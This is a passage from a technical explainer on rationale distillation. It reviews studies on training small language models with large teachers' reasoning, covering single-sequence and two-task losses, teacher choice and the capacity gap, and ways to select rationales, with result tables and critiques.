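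In the last term, the student predicts the label after reading the *teacher's* rationale. At inference it has only its own rationale, and if that is wrong, the label probably will be too. A good rationale nearly states the answer, so this term mostly trains the student to copy a conclusion it has just read. The label also gets little weight. If the loss is an average over tokens, two label tokens out of 29 get 7% of the weight, whereas the two-task loss has a separate term for the label.

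### What Hsieh and colleagues found

The teacher was PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. For each task, Hsieh and colleagues put about ten worked examples in its prompt, each with an input, a rationale and a label, and PaLM then generated rationales and labels for new inputs. They illustrate the idea with a question about how much more carpet someone with 16 square feet needs to cover an 11-by-15-foot room. The rationale includes "Area = length × width", a rule that a small model might need many labelled problems to infer.

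The students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. In two of the four data sets, e-SNLI and ANLI, the student decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool models. CQA has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems. The scores below are the 220-million-parameter student's accuracy with human labels and PaLM's rationales, averaged over four training runs. The last column shows how much of the training set the two-task student needed to beat a label-only student trained on all of it.

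| Data set | Training examples | Labels only | Single sequence | Two tasks | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.51 | 12.5% |
| ANLI | 16,946 | 43.58 | 43.50 | 49.58 | 25% |
| CQA | 8,766 | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.29 | 75% |
| SVAMP | 720 | 62.63 | 63.00 | 65.50 | 80% |

Two-task training did best on every data set, while single-sequence training did worse than labels alone on ANLI and CQA. The gain was large only on ANLI, where it was six points, or about 60 more correct answers on a test of 1,000. On SVAMP, the gain of 2.9 points amounts to about six of the 200 test problems. Hsieh and colleagues say their method needs over 50% fewer training examples on average, with savings of 87.5% and 75% on the two sentence-pair tasks and 25% and 20% on the other two. Rationales from a 20-billion-parameter teacher also helped on all four data sets, though less.

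"Distilling Step-by-Step" reports that its small students outperform the large model, PaLM. With human labels they did so on all four data sets, and the student needed 220 million parameters on e-SNLI, 770 million on ANLI and SVAMP, and 11 billion on CQA. But PaLM had only the ten or so examples in its prompt, while the students trained on hundreds or thousands of human labels. On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM with 80% of the training set, and a student of the same size trained only on labels did not match PaLM even with the full set. On e-SNLI, the smallest student beat PaLM with 0.1% of the training set (about 550 examples), which suggests that PaLM with a prompt was not hard to beat on that task.

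Hsieh and colleagues also gave PaLM some benefit from the human labels by training a 220-million-parameter T5 to answer from PaLM's output. The small students trained on two tasks still beat this extra-input method on all four data sets. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of tuning PaLM might do better, but these need far more computing power. The result therefore shows that a small model trained on labels and rationales can beat a prompted large model, but it doesn't show how the small model would compare with a fine-tuned large model.

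Hsieh and colleagues also ran the experiment without human labels, training the students on PaLM's labels as well as its rationales. The students then beat PaLM on three of the four data sets. Beating it on ANLI and CQA required the 11-billion-parameter student, whereas a 770-million-parameter student had been enough on ANLI with human labels. On SVAMP, even the 11-billion-parameter student scored below PaLM. It caught up with PaLM after Hsieh and colleagues added 2,305 unlabelled problems from ASDiv, a similar data set. A student trained only on labels still scored below PaLM when given the same extra problems.

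### When the student writes its reasoning first

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested the single sequence much more widely, on 18 tasks that included maths, common-sense questions, sentiment and topic classification, and paraphrase detection. For each task they collected 20,000 examples with rationales from GPT-3.5. They kept only rationales that led to the correct answer, asking GPT-3.5 up to ten times to get one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on the rationales and labels, and a second copy on the labels alone. They had the student answer each test question ten times and took the most common answer.

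Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four maths data sets, and also on two sets of school science questions. It fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The drop was 9.2 points on a task where the student decides whether two questions mean the same thing, or 4.7 points after a search for better training settings. Using a different student, teacher or prompt did not change which tasks gained or lost accuracy.

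Poor-quality rationales do not seem to explain the harm. Zhu and colleagues checked 360 of them with GPT-4o, which judged only one unhelpful, and a person overruled that verdict. When they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the harm came from the rationales' content rather than their length or format.

They also examined 100 questions that the rationale student got wrong and the label-only student got right. In 57, the student's reasoning was illogical. In 18, it made sense but missed the point, as when the student labeled a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference "business" instead of "technology". In 23, the student restated the question and then guessed. Only two answers contradicted the student's reasoning. This fits the split of the loss given earlier, since the students had learned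 to draw a conclusion from a rationale but often wrote poor rationales.

The gains were largest on tasks that the label-only student found hard. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship, where $\text{Acc}$ is the label-only student's accuracy as a fraction:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx 0.673 - 0.803 \times \text{Acc}$$

The paper prints the slope as positive, but its text and plots describe gains that shrink as accuracy rises, so the sign should be negative. The predicted gain reaches zero at an accuracy of about 84%. This is a rough guide, since it comes from 18 tasks and one student model, but it suggests training a label-only student first, which takes little compute, and considering rationales if the result is poor. Rationales also raised the training time of the 7-billion-parameter student from about 25 to about 40 minutes.

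Maths gained so much partly because a label-only student has to produce the final number immediately, with no room to calculate. That may also explain why the single sequence gained more than 40 points on SVAMP for Zhu and colleagues but only 0.4 for Hsieh and colleagues. In Hsieh and colleagues' carpet example, the answer is the expression (11 × 15) − 16, not the number 149. If their SVAMP labels have the same form, they already contain most of the working. Zhu and colleagues also used a much larger student and more training examples.

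#### Confidence

Rationales often made the student's confidence more reliable, even where accuracy did not improve. Zhu and colleagues took the share of the ten answers that agreed as the student's confidence. They sorted test questions into ten groups $B_m$ by confidence and computed the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

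Calibration error measures the gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy, so a student that is 90% confident but right 40% of the time has a large error. Training with rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five data sets where it helped most, four of them maths, the average error was 0.122 for the untuned model with plain examples in its prompt, 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after training with rationales. Label-only training had made the student very confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Good calibration matters if the shop wants to pass doubtful messages to a person, although it has to generate ten rationales per message to get the confidence score.

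### Labels against rationales on spacecraft telemetry

*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training on labels alone worked clearly better than adding rationales. The student reads a table of measurements from a motor-driven hinge that unfolds part of a spacecraft, such as a solar array, and predicts the fault, its severity, the remaining life and the maintenance action. A simulator produced 8,000 training records and 800 test records. Three more test sets of 400 records each have different temperatures, different hardware units or noisier sensors. The score is macro F1, averaged over the four outputs. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

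Eleven large models served as teachers for the same 3-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each teacher was given both the measurements and the correct labels, and wrote two to four pieces of evidence and a paragraph of reasoning to justify the labels. The prompt asked teachers to reason like an engineer reading the data, without mentioning that the labels had been supplied.

#### The filter

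A program then applied four checks to each rationale, and only those that passed went into the training set:

- The output had to be valid JSON, a structured text format, with two to four pieces of evidence and some reasoning.
- Every number quoted in the evidence had to appear in the table of measurements for that record.
- The four labels had to match the correct ones, and an estimate of the hinge's spare motor force had to be close to the true value.
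- The text could not contain phrases that referred to a supplied label or to the "ground truth", because the student will have no such label in use.

The teachers' rationales failed in different ways. The checks rejected 622 rationales from Ling-flash-2.0, 507 of them because the program could not read the output. They rejected 205 from GLM-5.3, 194 of them because they quoted a number that was not in the table. All four checks are exact and take little compute, but none can detect a rationale that quotes numbers from the table and draws the wrong conclusion from them.

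#### What the students learned

Sun and colleagues first trained students only on rationales that ended with the label. This failed with both teachers, and the student scored 0.375 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.271 with Qwen3-32B. They then used each rationale twice and added 2,400 examples that had only labels, which raised the scores to 0.767 and 0.673. For the student of Qwen2.5-72B, this also increased the training set from 778 rows to 3,956, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from the plain labels and how much from having five times as much data.

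The best distilled student scored 0.780, while the same small model trained on labels alone for all 8,000 records scored 0.868. The label-only model also beat every distilled student at unusual temperatures (0.840 against 0.772) and with noisy sensors (0.752 against 0.678), and was about level with the best of them on different hardware (0.705 against 0.712).

The data volumes differed here too. The best distilled student had 2,400 label-only rows and 2,044 rationales, so it saw labels for at most 4,444 different records, little more than half as many as the label-only model. Sun and colleagues did not train a student on the 2,400 labels alone, which would have shown whether the rationales added anything. The comparison does show what a developer with 8,000 labelled records would have lost by using this recipe. It is weak evidence about the two-task method, because these students wrote their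 evidence and reasoning before giving an answer. XGBoost, a standard method for tables that uses no language model, scored 0.904 on the main test, higher than any of them, though it did worse than the label-only model with noisy sensors.

The distilled students give an explanation with each diagnosis, and at least 99.6% of the numbers they quote as evidence appear in the input table. Sun and colleagues point out that this does not show that the reasoning is correct or that the quoted values led to the diagnosis.

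#### Ranking the teachers

The best teachers in this experiment were not the ones that were best at the task. Sun and colleagues tested the teachers themselves on up to 150 records each, without showing them the labels:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Rationales kept | Share passing the filter | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.503 | 2,044 | 82% | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.383 | 687 | 86% | 0.773 |
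| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.422 | 778 | 97% | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.375 | 584 | 73% | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 226 | 49% | 0.670 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 0.405 | 288 | 72% | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.582 | 122 | 99% | 0.589 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 0.202 | 178 | 22% | 0.536 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.459 | 146 | 92% | 0.515 |
| Hy4-preview | 0.489 | 169 | 88% | 0.390 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 111 | 35% | 0.285 |

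Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The students' scores had a correlation of −0.07 with their teachers' own scores, 0.17 with the pass rate, and 0.92 with the number of rationales kept.

The first result is less surprising because the teachers were given the correct labels, so a teacher that would have misdiagnosed a fault could still explain it. The strong link with the number of rationales is partly due to budget, because Sun and colleagues set a different generation target for each teacher to control costs. More rationales also stopped helping at some point, since DeepSeek-V3's student, trained on a third as many, scored almost as well as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. Each student was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The two worst students often produced output that the program could not read, and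 their teachers had written the longest rationales.

### Rationales in training only

If a student writes poor rationales, one solution is never to let it use them. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, follow the same idea as the two-task method with a different design. They added a small classifier to a language model, which picks the label from the model's internal state at the last token of the input. The model's ordinary output layer, which predicts the next token, trains on the input followed by the teacher's rationale and the label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the next-token loss and the classifier's loss:

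$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each loss counts, and both losses update the same underlying model. At inference, only the classifier runs. Its input is the model's state before any rationale begins, so its output doesn't depend on a generated rationale.

The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the correct label and had to justify it in two to five sentences without stating it. The test was seven language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called SuperGLUE, on which Gemini itself averaged 86.40 with step-by-step reasoning. The students' averages were:

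| Student | Classifier trained on labels only | Rationales in training only | Student writes a rationale in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.29 | 87.52 | 71.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.09 | 87.23 | 78.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.34 | 81.57 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.50 | 85.05 | – |

The 8-billion-parameter students scored 8 to 15 points lower when they had to write a rationale before answering than when they were trained on labels alone. They were also about 100 times slower, with Llama-3.1-8B handling 415 questions a second with the classifier and about four a second when it wrote out its reasoning.

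Training on rationales produced small gains for three of the four students and a gain of 4.2 points for the fourth, the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Each figure comes from one run. More than half of Llama's gain comes from one task with 400 training examples, where its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 89.2%. But when Xu and colleagues left out the rationales and kept the next-token loss on the inputs and labels, the same student scored 91.4% on that task. So the rationales weren't needed for that jump, which may reflect an unlucky baseline run. Across all seven tasks, the student trained without rationales averaged 78.44, so 3.1 of the 4.2 points depended on having them.

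Xu and colleagues also paired each training example with another example's rationale while keeping its correct label. The average score fell to 82.54 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 65.06 for the 3-billion one, both well below label-only training. A student can't just ignore irrelevant rationales. Weighting the rationale loss too heavily can also hurt performance. At $\alpha = 1$, Qwen3-4B scored 83.61, below its label-only baseline, and it beat that baseline only when $\alpha$ was lowered to 0.5.

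### When a rationale adds information and when it adds noise

A rationale helps most when it contains something the student could not easily learn from the label, such as the steps of a calculation or a general rule. For example, if the shop has a rule that a double charge on a returned item goes under billing, a rationale that applies this rule gives the student something to reuse on other messages, whereas "The customer is asking about a charge, so this is billing" gives it very little.

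Rationales can contain facts that are missing from the student's input, if those facts hold across the whole task. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, worked with data in tables, such as loan applications. Without extra information, a teacher explains a loan default with common sense, which can be wrong for a particular data set. They therefore gave the teacher each record's correct label, statistics for the whole training set and 16 similar records. The student saw only the record, so it had to memorise the patterns. For example, it could learn from the rationales that a certain document appears in 77.8% of applications that end in default and 70.4% of the others.

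The extra evidence did not reliably help by itself. Liang and colleagues also tested rationales with a fixed structure, in which the teacher analyses the record on its own, compares it with the statistics, and then describes patterns and differences among the similar records. The scores below are macro F1 for predicting the occupation group of people on a dating site, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher:

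| Student | Untuned | Free-form rationales | Free-form, teacher sees extra evidence | Structured, teacher sees extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46.0 | 46.8 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 50.3 | 56.1 |

Free-form rationales left two of the three students worse than they were before training. When the teacher had the extra evidence but no fixed structure, it wrote, for example, that "the most similar historical cases" are mostly not in science or technology, which is useless to a student that can't see those cases. Under the structured prompt, the teacher could not refer to similarity scores and had to say which combinations of features the cases shared. This prompt produced the best student in each row.

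Liang and colleagues also discarded any teacher output whose final prediction did not match the label the teacher had been given, and ran the teacher again. They dropped the roughly 1% of rationales that were unusually long and rambling. They then tested the students' own rationales on four classification data sets. The rationales quoted about 69,000 numbers, including statistics that the students had to recall from training, and only 15 were wrong. GPT-5.5 read each rationale without its conclusion and inferred the student's answer at least 97% of the time. As with the spacecraft students, this shows that the rationales match the answers, but not that the rationales caused the answers.

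The structured rationales did not always help. When the students predicted a diamond's price instead of a class, Llama's typical error rose from about $1,200 with free-form rationales to about $1,530 with structured ones, while Gemma's fell from about $1,150 to $950. Liang and colleagues suggest that predicting a price requires finer numerical precision than a student can easily learn from a written explanation. Their comparison doesn't include a student fine-tuned on labels alone, but XGBoost, which learns only from labels, scored 58.8 on the dating-site task, higher than every student in the table.

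## Choosing the teacher and the difficulty of its reasoning

The most accurate model the online shop can afford may not be its best teacher. In the spacecraft experiment, the teachers' own scores did not predict their students' scores, but those teachers were given the correct labels. When teachers have to find the answers themselves, it is less clear whether a small student can learn from reasoning far beyond anything it could write. Distillation may work badly when the teacher is much more capable than the student, a problem researchers call the *capacity gap*.

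### The case for easier reasoning

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on teachers' solutions to competition-style problems from MATH's 7,500-problem training set. To test the effect of reasoning length, they compared two teachers with 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B-Preview writes long solutions that try several approaches and abandon the ones that fail, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes short, direct ones. To test the effect of teacher size, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

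| Student | Long rationales | Short rationales | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
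| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short rationales, and every larger one did better with long rationales. The size of the teacher mattered less. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one.

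Some of these differences come from only a few problems. The average counts all five tests equally, although MATH has 5,000 problems and the two contest tests, AMC and AIME, have 40 and 30. One AIME problem moves the average by two thirds of a point. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's loss from long rationales is well supported, because it lost 10.7 points on MATH and 7.9 on the 1,319 school problems of GSM8K. But the 3.5 points that the smallest Qwen student lost with the large teacher come mostly from five AMC problems, and 10.5 of the 13.7 points that the 32-billion-parameter student gained from long rationales come from 18 contest problems. With two other pairs of large and small teachers, from the Gemma and Llama families, the small students' differences ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points, with no clear direction.

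Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns best from text close to what it would write itself. The tokens that fine-tuning made much more likely were mainly stylistic words, such as "wait" and "But". A 3-billion-parameter student wrote 3,385 tokens per answer on average after training on long rationales, against 576 after training on short ones. In the example they print, the student trained on long rationales repeats itself and never stops. Subject knowledge may matter too, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics lost less from long rationales than the general model of the same size.

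Their remedy, *Mix Distillation*, combines the two kinds of data. Trained on one fifth long rationales and four fifths short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone (40.3 and 43.4), and wrote 1,249 tokens per answer. Taking one fifth of the rationales from the 72-billion-parameter teacher and the rest from the small teacher gave 45.8. One fifth was the best proportion they tried.

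### The case for the stronger teacher

When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments with the same data and training settings, as described earlier, most distilled students scored below the untuned student. A large part of the table above therefore compares how much harm each teacher did. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't know why the students got worse. The training may have made them forget things, or the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the data already used to train these students to follow instructions. Runs with fewer parameter updates did less damage.

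They also object to how Li and colleagues chose the training problems. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers had solved, which left 4,539 for the size comparison and 5,383 for the length comparison. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the rationales. But a developer would use every problem the teacher solved, and the filter removes the advantage a stronger teacher has from solving more problems, including harder ones.

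#### A test on tasks that distillation can improve

Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed a test closer to what a developer would do. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking who holds an object after several swaps. Earlier work had found that recent models improve on these tasks, but not on mathematics, when their prompts contain many worked examples, which suggested that a student could learn something from these tasks.

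The researchers gave a few worked examples to four teachers and four untuned students, and kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points higher than the students'. Most tasks had 250 examples, and they used three fifths of these for training. Each student trained on every training example that its teacher had answered correctly. All the students were smaller than their teachers. The size comparison used Qwen2.5 teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

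A task counted as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest student sizes and its lead shrank or reversed as student size increased.

| Comparison | Tasks | Distillation reliably helped | Capacity gap | No capacity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B against 72B teacher | 15 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Short against long rationales | 15 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma teachers, 9B against 27B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

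Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap "does not consistently dominate". That fits the second and third rows, but the first row shows a gap on most of the tasks where distillation worked. The table below averages their scores over all 15 tasks. The untuned scores cover every example in each task, while the other scores cover only the test examples.

| Student | Untuned | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short rationales | Long rationales |
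|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, did 4.4 points better with the smaller teacher, and the other three did about two points better with the larger one. So only the smallest student showed a capacity gap for teacher size here. Long rationales were slightly better for every student, including the smallest. Either teacher improved every student by at least 11 points, much more than the difference between teachers.

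#### Why the stronger teacher won

The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from producing more correct answers for the student to train on. In one task, the model has to close an unfinished sequence of brackets. The 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the 150 training examples and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Their 1.5-billion-parameter students scored 49.7% and 13.0%, respectively, over three training runs.

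Kajitsuka and colleagues then repeated the test with Li and colleagues' filter. On the bracket task, the average difference between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. Over all 15 tasks, the filter lowered the average score of the large teacher's students by 3.6 points, to 64.3, and that of the small teacher's students by 1.8, to 65.7. The weaker teacher was thus slightly better on average when both sets of students learned from the same problems, much as Li and colleagues had found for their smallest students. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that a stronger teacher is clearly worth choosing when it supplies at least 1.3 times as many correct examples, a figure they derived from only two tasks.

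Most of these results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task. On the eight tasks with a gap, the weaker teacher's lead at the smallest size ranged from 2 to 26 points, and a lead of 2 could easily be chance. Four tasks were rerun with three random seeds, but the first run on those tasks had shown no gap or little benefit from distillation. The reruns make those results more reliable but don't show whether the gaps on the other tasks would appear again.

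#### A remedy that depended on the training settings

Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a problem with Mix Distillation. A model updates its parameters once per batch of examples, so for $N$ training examples

$$\text{updates} = \frac{N \times \text{passes through the data}}{\text{examples per update}}$$

Li and colleagues' code made two passes over the training data in every case, with 2 examples per update for ordinary distillation ($N$ updates) and 20 for the mixture ($N/10$ updates). Fewer updates did less harm in this setting, so the mixture had an advantage unrelated to its contents. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with 20 examples per update throughout, the large teacher's rationales alone did as well as the mixture or better.

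### Where the two papers still disagree

Both papers accept that the capacity gap exists, and in both the larger students do better with the larger teacher. They give different advice for small students. Li and colleagues recommend short rationales or a small teacher for students of up to 3 billion parameters. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher at any student size, if distillation helps at all and the teachers differ substantially.

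The two papers also reach opposite results on length, possibly because their tasks differ. Students trained by the same verbose teacher wrote 339 to 449 tokens per answer on BIG-Bench Hard, while the mathematics student wrote 3,385. The newer test is therefore weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, where Li and colleagues saw small students lose track. Settling the question would require testing small students on a task that needs very long reasoning and on which distillation beats the untuned student, which neither paper does.

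The dispute over mixing is only partly resolved. The corrected comparison used a 7-billion-parameter student and a mixture of two teachers' rationales. Li and colleagues' main results were for 3-billion-parameter students, and they also mixed long and short rationales. Mixing may help in those cases, but the published gains can't show it because of the difference in updates.

For the shop, whose rationales are a sentence or two long, the evidence supports using the stronger teacher unless the student is very small. A developer who needs a 1.5-billion-parameter student to do competition mathematics should start with short rationales and first check that training improves the student at all.

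### Using several teachers

A developer can train a student on several teachers instead of choosing one, but *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reports that students' scores eventually fell as more teachers were added. The experiments used TinyLLM, an existing method that adds a separate rationale loss for each teacher. The paper attributes the drop to conflicts between the teachers' rationales.

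The remedy is to give the student one rationale per question. Some versions use a small model that reads the question and predicts which teacher will explain it best. Others also use the rationales. The table gives the average accuracy on four multiple-choice data sets for a student with 783 million parameters and four teachers. The best teacher scored 68.3.

| What the student trained on | Accuracy |
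|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 46.7 |
| Labels only | 63.2 |
| Labels and all four teachers' rationales | 62.5 |
| Labels and one rationale merged from all four by a large model | 63.3 |
| Labels and one selected rationale, depending on the selection method | 64.5 to 67.6 |

Training on all the rationales was slightly worse than training on labels alone, but selecting one rationale beat labels alone by up to 4.4 points. Two of the four teachers scored about 50, well below the student trained on labels, so part of the benefit of selection probably comes from avoiding their rationales. Two of the selection models also need their own training data.

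### Selecting rationales by difficulty

Even with one teacher, some rationales help a given student more than others. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, let the student's own probabilities decide which to keep. Their method, MoRSD, measures the student's perplexity on the correct answer with and without the rationale, where perplexity is low if the student finds the answer likely. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$ and a rationale $r$, the *rationale difficulty* is

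$$\text{RD}(r, q) = \frac{\text{perplexity of } a \text{ given } q \text{ and } r}{\text{perplexity of } a \text{ given } q}$$

Suppose the shop's untuned student gives "billing" a probability of 40% after reading the kettle message. If the label is one token, its perplexity is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If a rationale raises the probability to 90%, the perplexity falls to 1.11 and the rationale difficulty is 1.11/2.5, or 0.44. A misleading rationale that lowers the probability to 20% raises the perplexity to 5 and has a difficulty of 5/2.5, or 2.

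MoRSD asks the teacher for many rationales per question and then filters them in three steps:

1. It removes rationales with wrong answers until the share of correct ones reaches a chosen level.
2. It compares the remaining rationales for a question by their shared three-word sequences and repeatedly drops one of the most similar pair, until six are left.
3. It keeps the three with the lowest difficulty.

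The teacher was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the students were Flan-T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% over training on unfiltered rationales, but much of it came from one task, tracking swapped objects. The 250-million-parameter student gained 32 points on that task (67.1% to 99.6%). Its average gain was 6.0 points over all eight data sets and 2.2 without that task. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 4.4% to 7.0%, while the teacher scored 40.3%. The published comparison leaves out the untuned students, so readers can't tell from it how much of each score came from distillation.

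When Yan and colleagues trained the students on the teacher's answers instead of the correct labels, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points on each of four data sets. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher when they kept some rationales that had led the teacher to a wrong answer than when they used only correct rationales.

The name "difficulty" is slightly misleading because MoRSD measures only how easily the student gets the answer from a rationale, not how easily it could write the rationale, which is usually harder. A rationale that only states the answer would have a very low difficulty, and so would a sophisticated argument that the student could follow but never write. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not reflect whether the reasoning is sound. The method also doesn't reduce the teacher's computation, since the teacher still has to write all the rationales that the filter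 discards.

### Making the rationales consistent

A teacher may solve one speed problem by finding the speed and the next by setting up a proportion. Both solutions are correct, but the student has to learn two methods for one kind of problem. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces D-RPC, a method meant to make the teacher, GPT-5.1, reuse a small set of plans.

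First, the teacher sorts every training question by type, such as "arithmetic, unit rate". It then solves 5% of the questions and records the plan for each, for example "compute the unit rate, then multiply by the count". A clustering program groups similar types to form a bank of plans. In tests, the bank held about 50 to 250 plans. For each training question, the program finds the most relevant plans in the bank. The teacher picks one, or adapts one if none fits, and writes a detailed rationale that follows it. If the teacher writes a new plan and the answer is correct, the program later adds that plan to the bank. The student learns to write the plan, the rationale and the answer.

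The argument for this can be put in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. Write $P$ for the plan, $R$ for the rationale, $A$ for the answer and $Q$ for the question. The unpredictability of the training text splits into three parts:

$$H(P, R, A \mid Q) = H(P \mid Q) + H(R \mid P, Q) + H(A \mid R, P, Q)$$

With $K$ plans in the bank, the first part cannot exceed $\log K$. A smaller bank makes the training text more predictable, but a bank that is too small will have no suitable plan for some questions. In a test of five bank sizes on GSM8K, 75 plans did best (84.3%), although the others were all within 1.5 points.

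D-RPC had the highest average score over five data sets for both students. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.8, against 70.2 with the next best method, and Qwen3 1.7B scored 73.2, against 68.1. But the controls in the same paper suggest that the bank of plans contributed little. The table compares D-RPC with ordinary step-by-step explanations of at most six sentences, and with the D-RPC prompt used without plans. AQUA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems.

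| Teacher's instructions | Llama, AQUA | Llama, MATH | Qwen, AQUA | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain in up to six sentences | 64.0 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 49.2 |
| D-RPC's prompt without plans | 66.5 | 48.9 | 72.2 | 60.1 |
| D-RPC's prompt with matched plans | 67.5 | 48.8 | 74.8 | 59.7 |

The prompt alone produced all of the gain on MATH and most of it on AQUA. It calls for named steps with explicit calculations, and students trained with it wrote longer rationales than those trained with the six-sentence prompt, so the extra working may explain the improvement. On AQUA the plans added 1.0 and 2.5 points, the larger of which is about six of the 254 test questions. Plans drawn at random from the bank did nearly as well as matched ones.

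The bank did make the rationales more consistent. The teacher used 435 different plans in 9,922 AQUA rationales with the bank and 4,495 in 9,609 without it. The greater consistency barely changed what the students learned, which is evidence against inconsistent rationales limiting them. D-RPC also needs about twice as many teacher requests as ordinary distillation. A developer could get most of the benefit by asking for detailed, structured working and skipping the bank.

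Yang and colleagues also tested whether wrong rationales matter by removing the quarter of the teacher's MATH answers that were wrong. The students' scores changed by less than one point.

### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

This section assumes that the developer can see the teacher's reasoning, which is hidden in many commercial models. Developers usually get around this by asking for an explanation in the visible answer, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-5.1.

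A developer can control the length and format of such an explanation, but can't obtain the long exploratory kind that QwQ-32B-Preview writes, with its false starts and corrections. Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better without that kind in Li and colleagues' results, so its absence matters little for them. It matters more for larger students on hard mathematics, for which the developer has to use a model that shows its full reasoning, usually one with downloadable weights, even if a commercial model is more accurate. A less accurate teacher supplies fewer correct examples, which was the main disadvantage of the weaker teachers in Kajitsuka and colleagues' test.

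As a compromise, a developer could let the open model write the reasoning and discard rationales whose conclusions disagree with the commercial model's answers. This would help only where the developer has no human labels, and it would still miss any mistake that the two models share.

Hidden reasoning also makes a student's poor performance harder to diagnose. If a student trained on visible explanations does badly, it may be because the explanations skip steps in the teacher's hidden reasoning. The developer can test this by asking the teacher for more detailed explanations, but can't compare them with the original reasoning.

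### A procedure for choosing

Neither the teacher's accuracy nor the student's size is enough to decide the choice, so the safest method is to train small trial students, or pilots, and compare them. The shop would do this as follows.

1. **Set aside two groups of human-labelled messages.** The shop uses one group to compare the pilots and saves the other for the final test. The winning pilot's score on the first group will be a little too high, because luck helps to decide which pilot wins.

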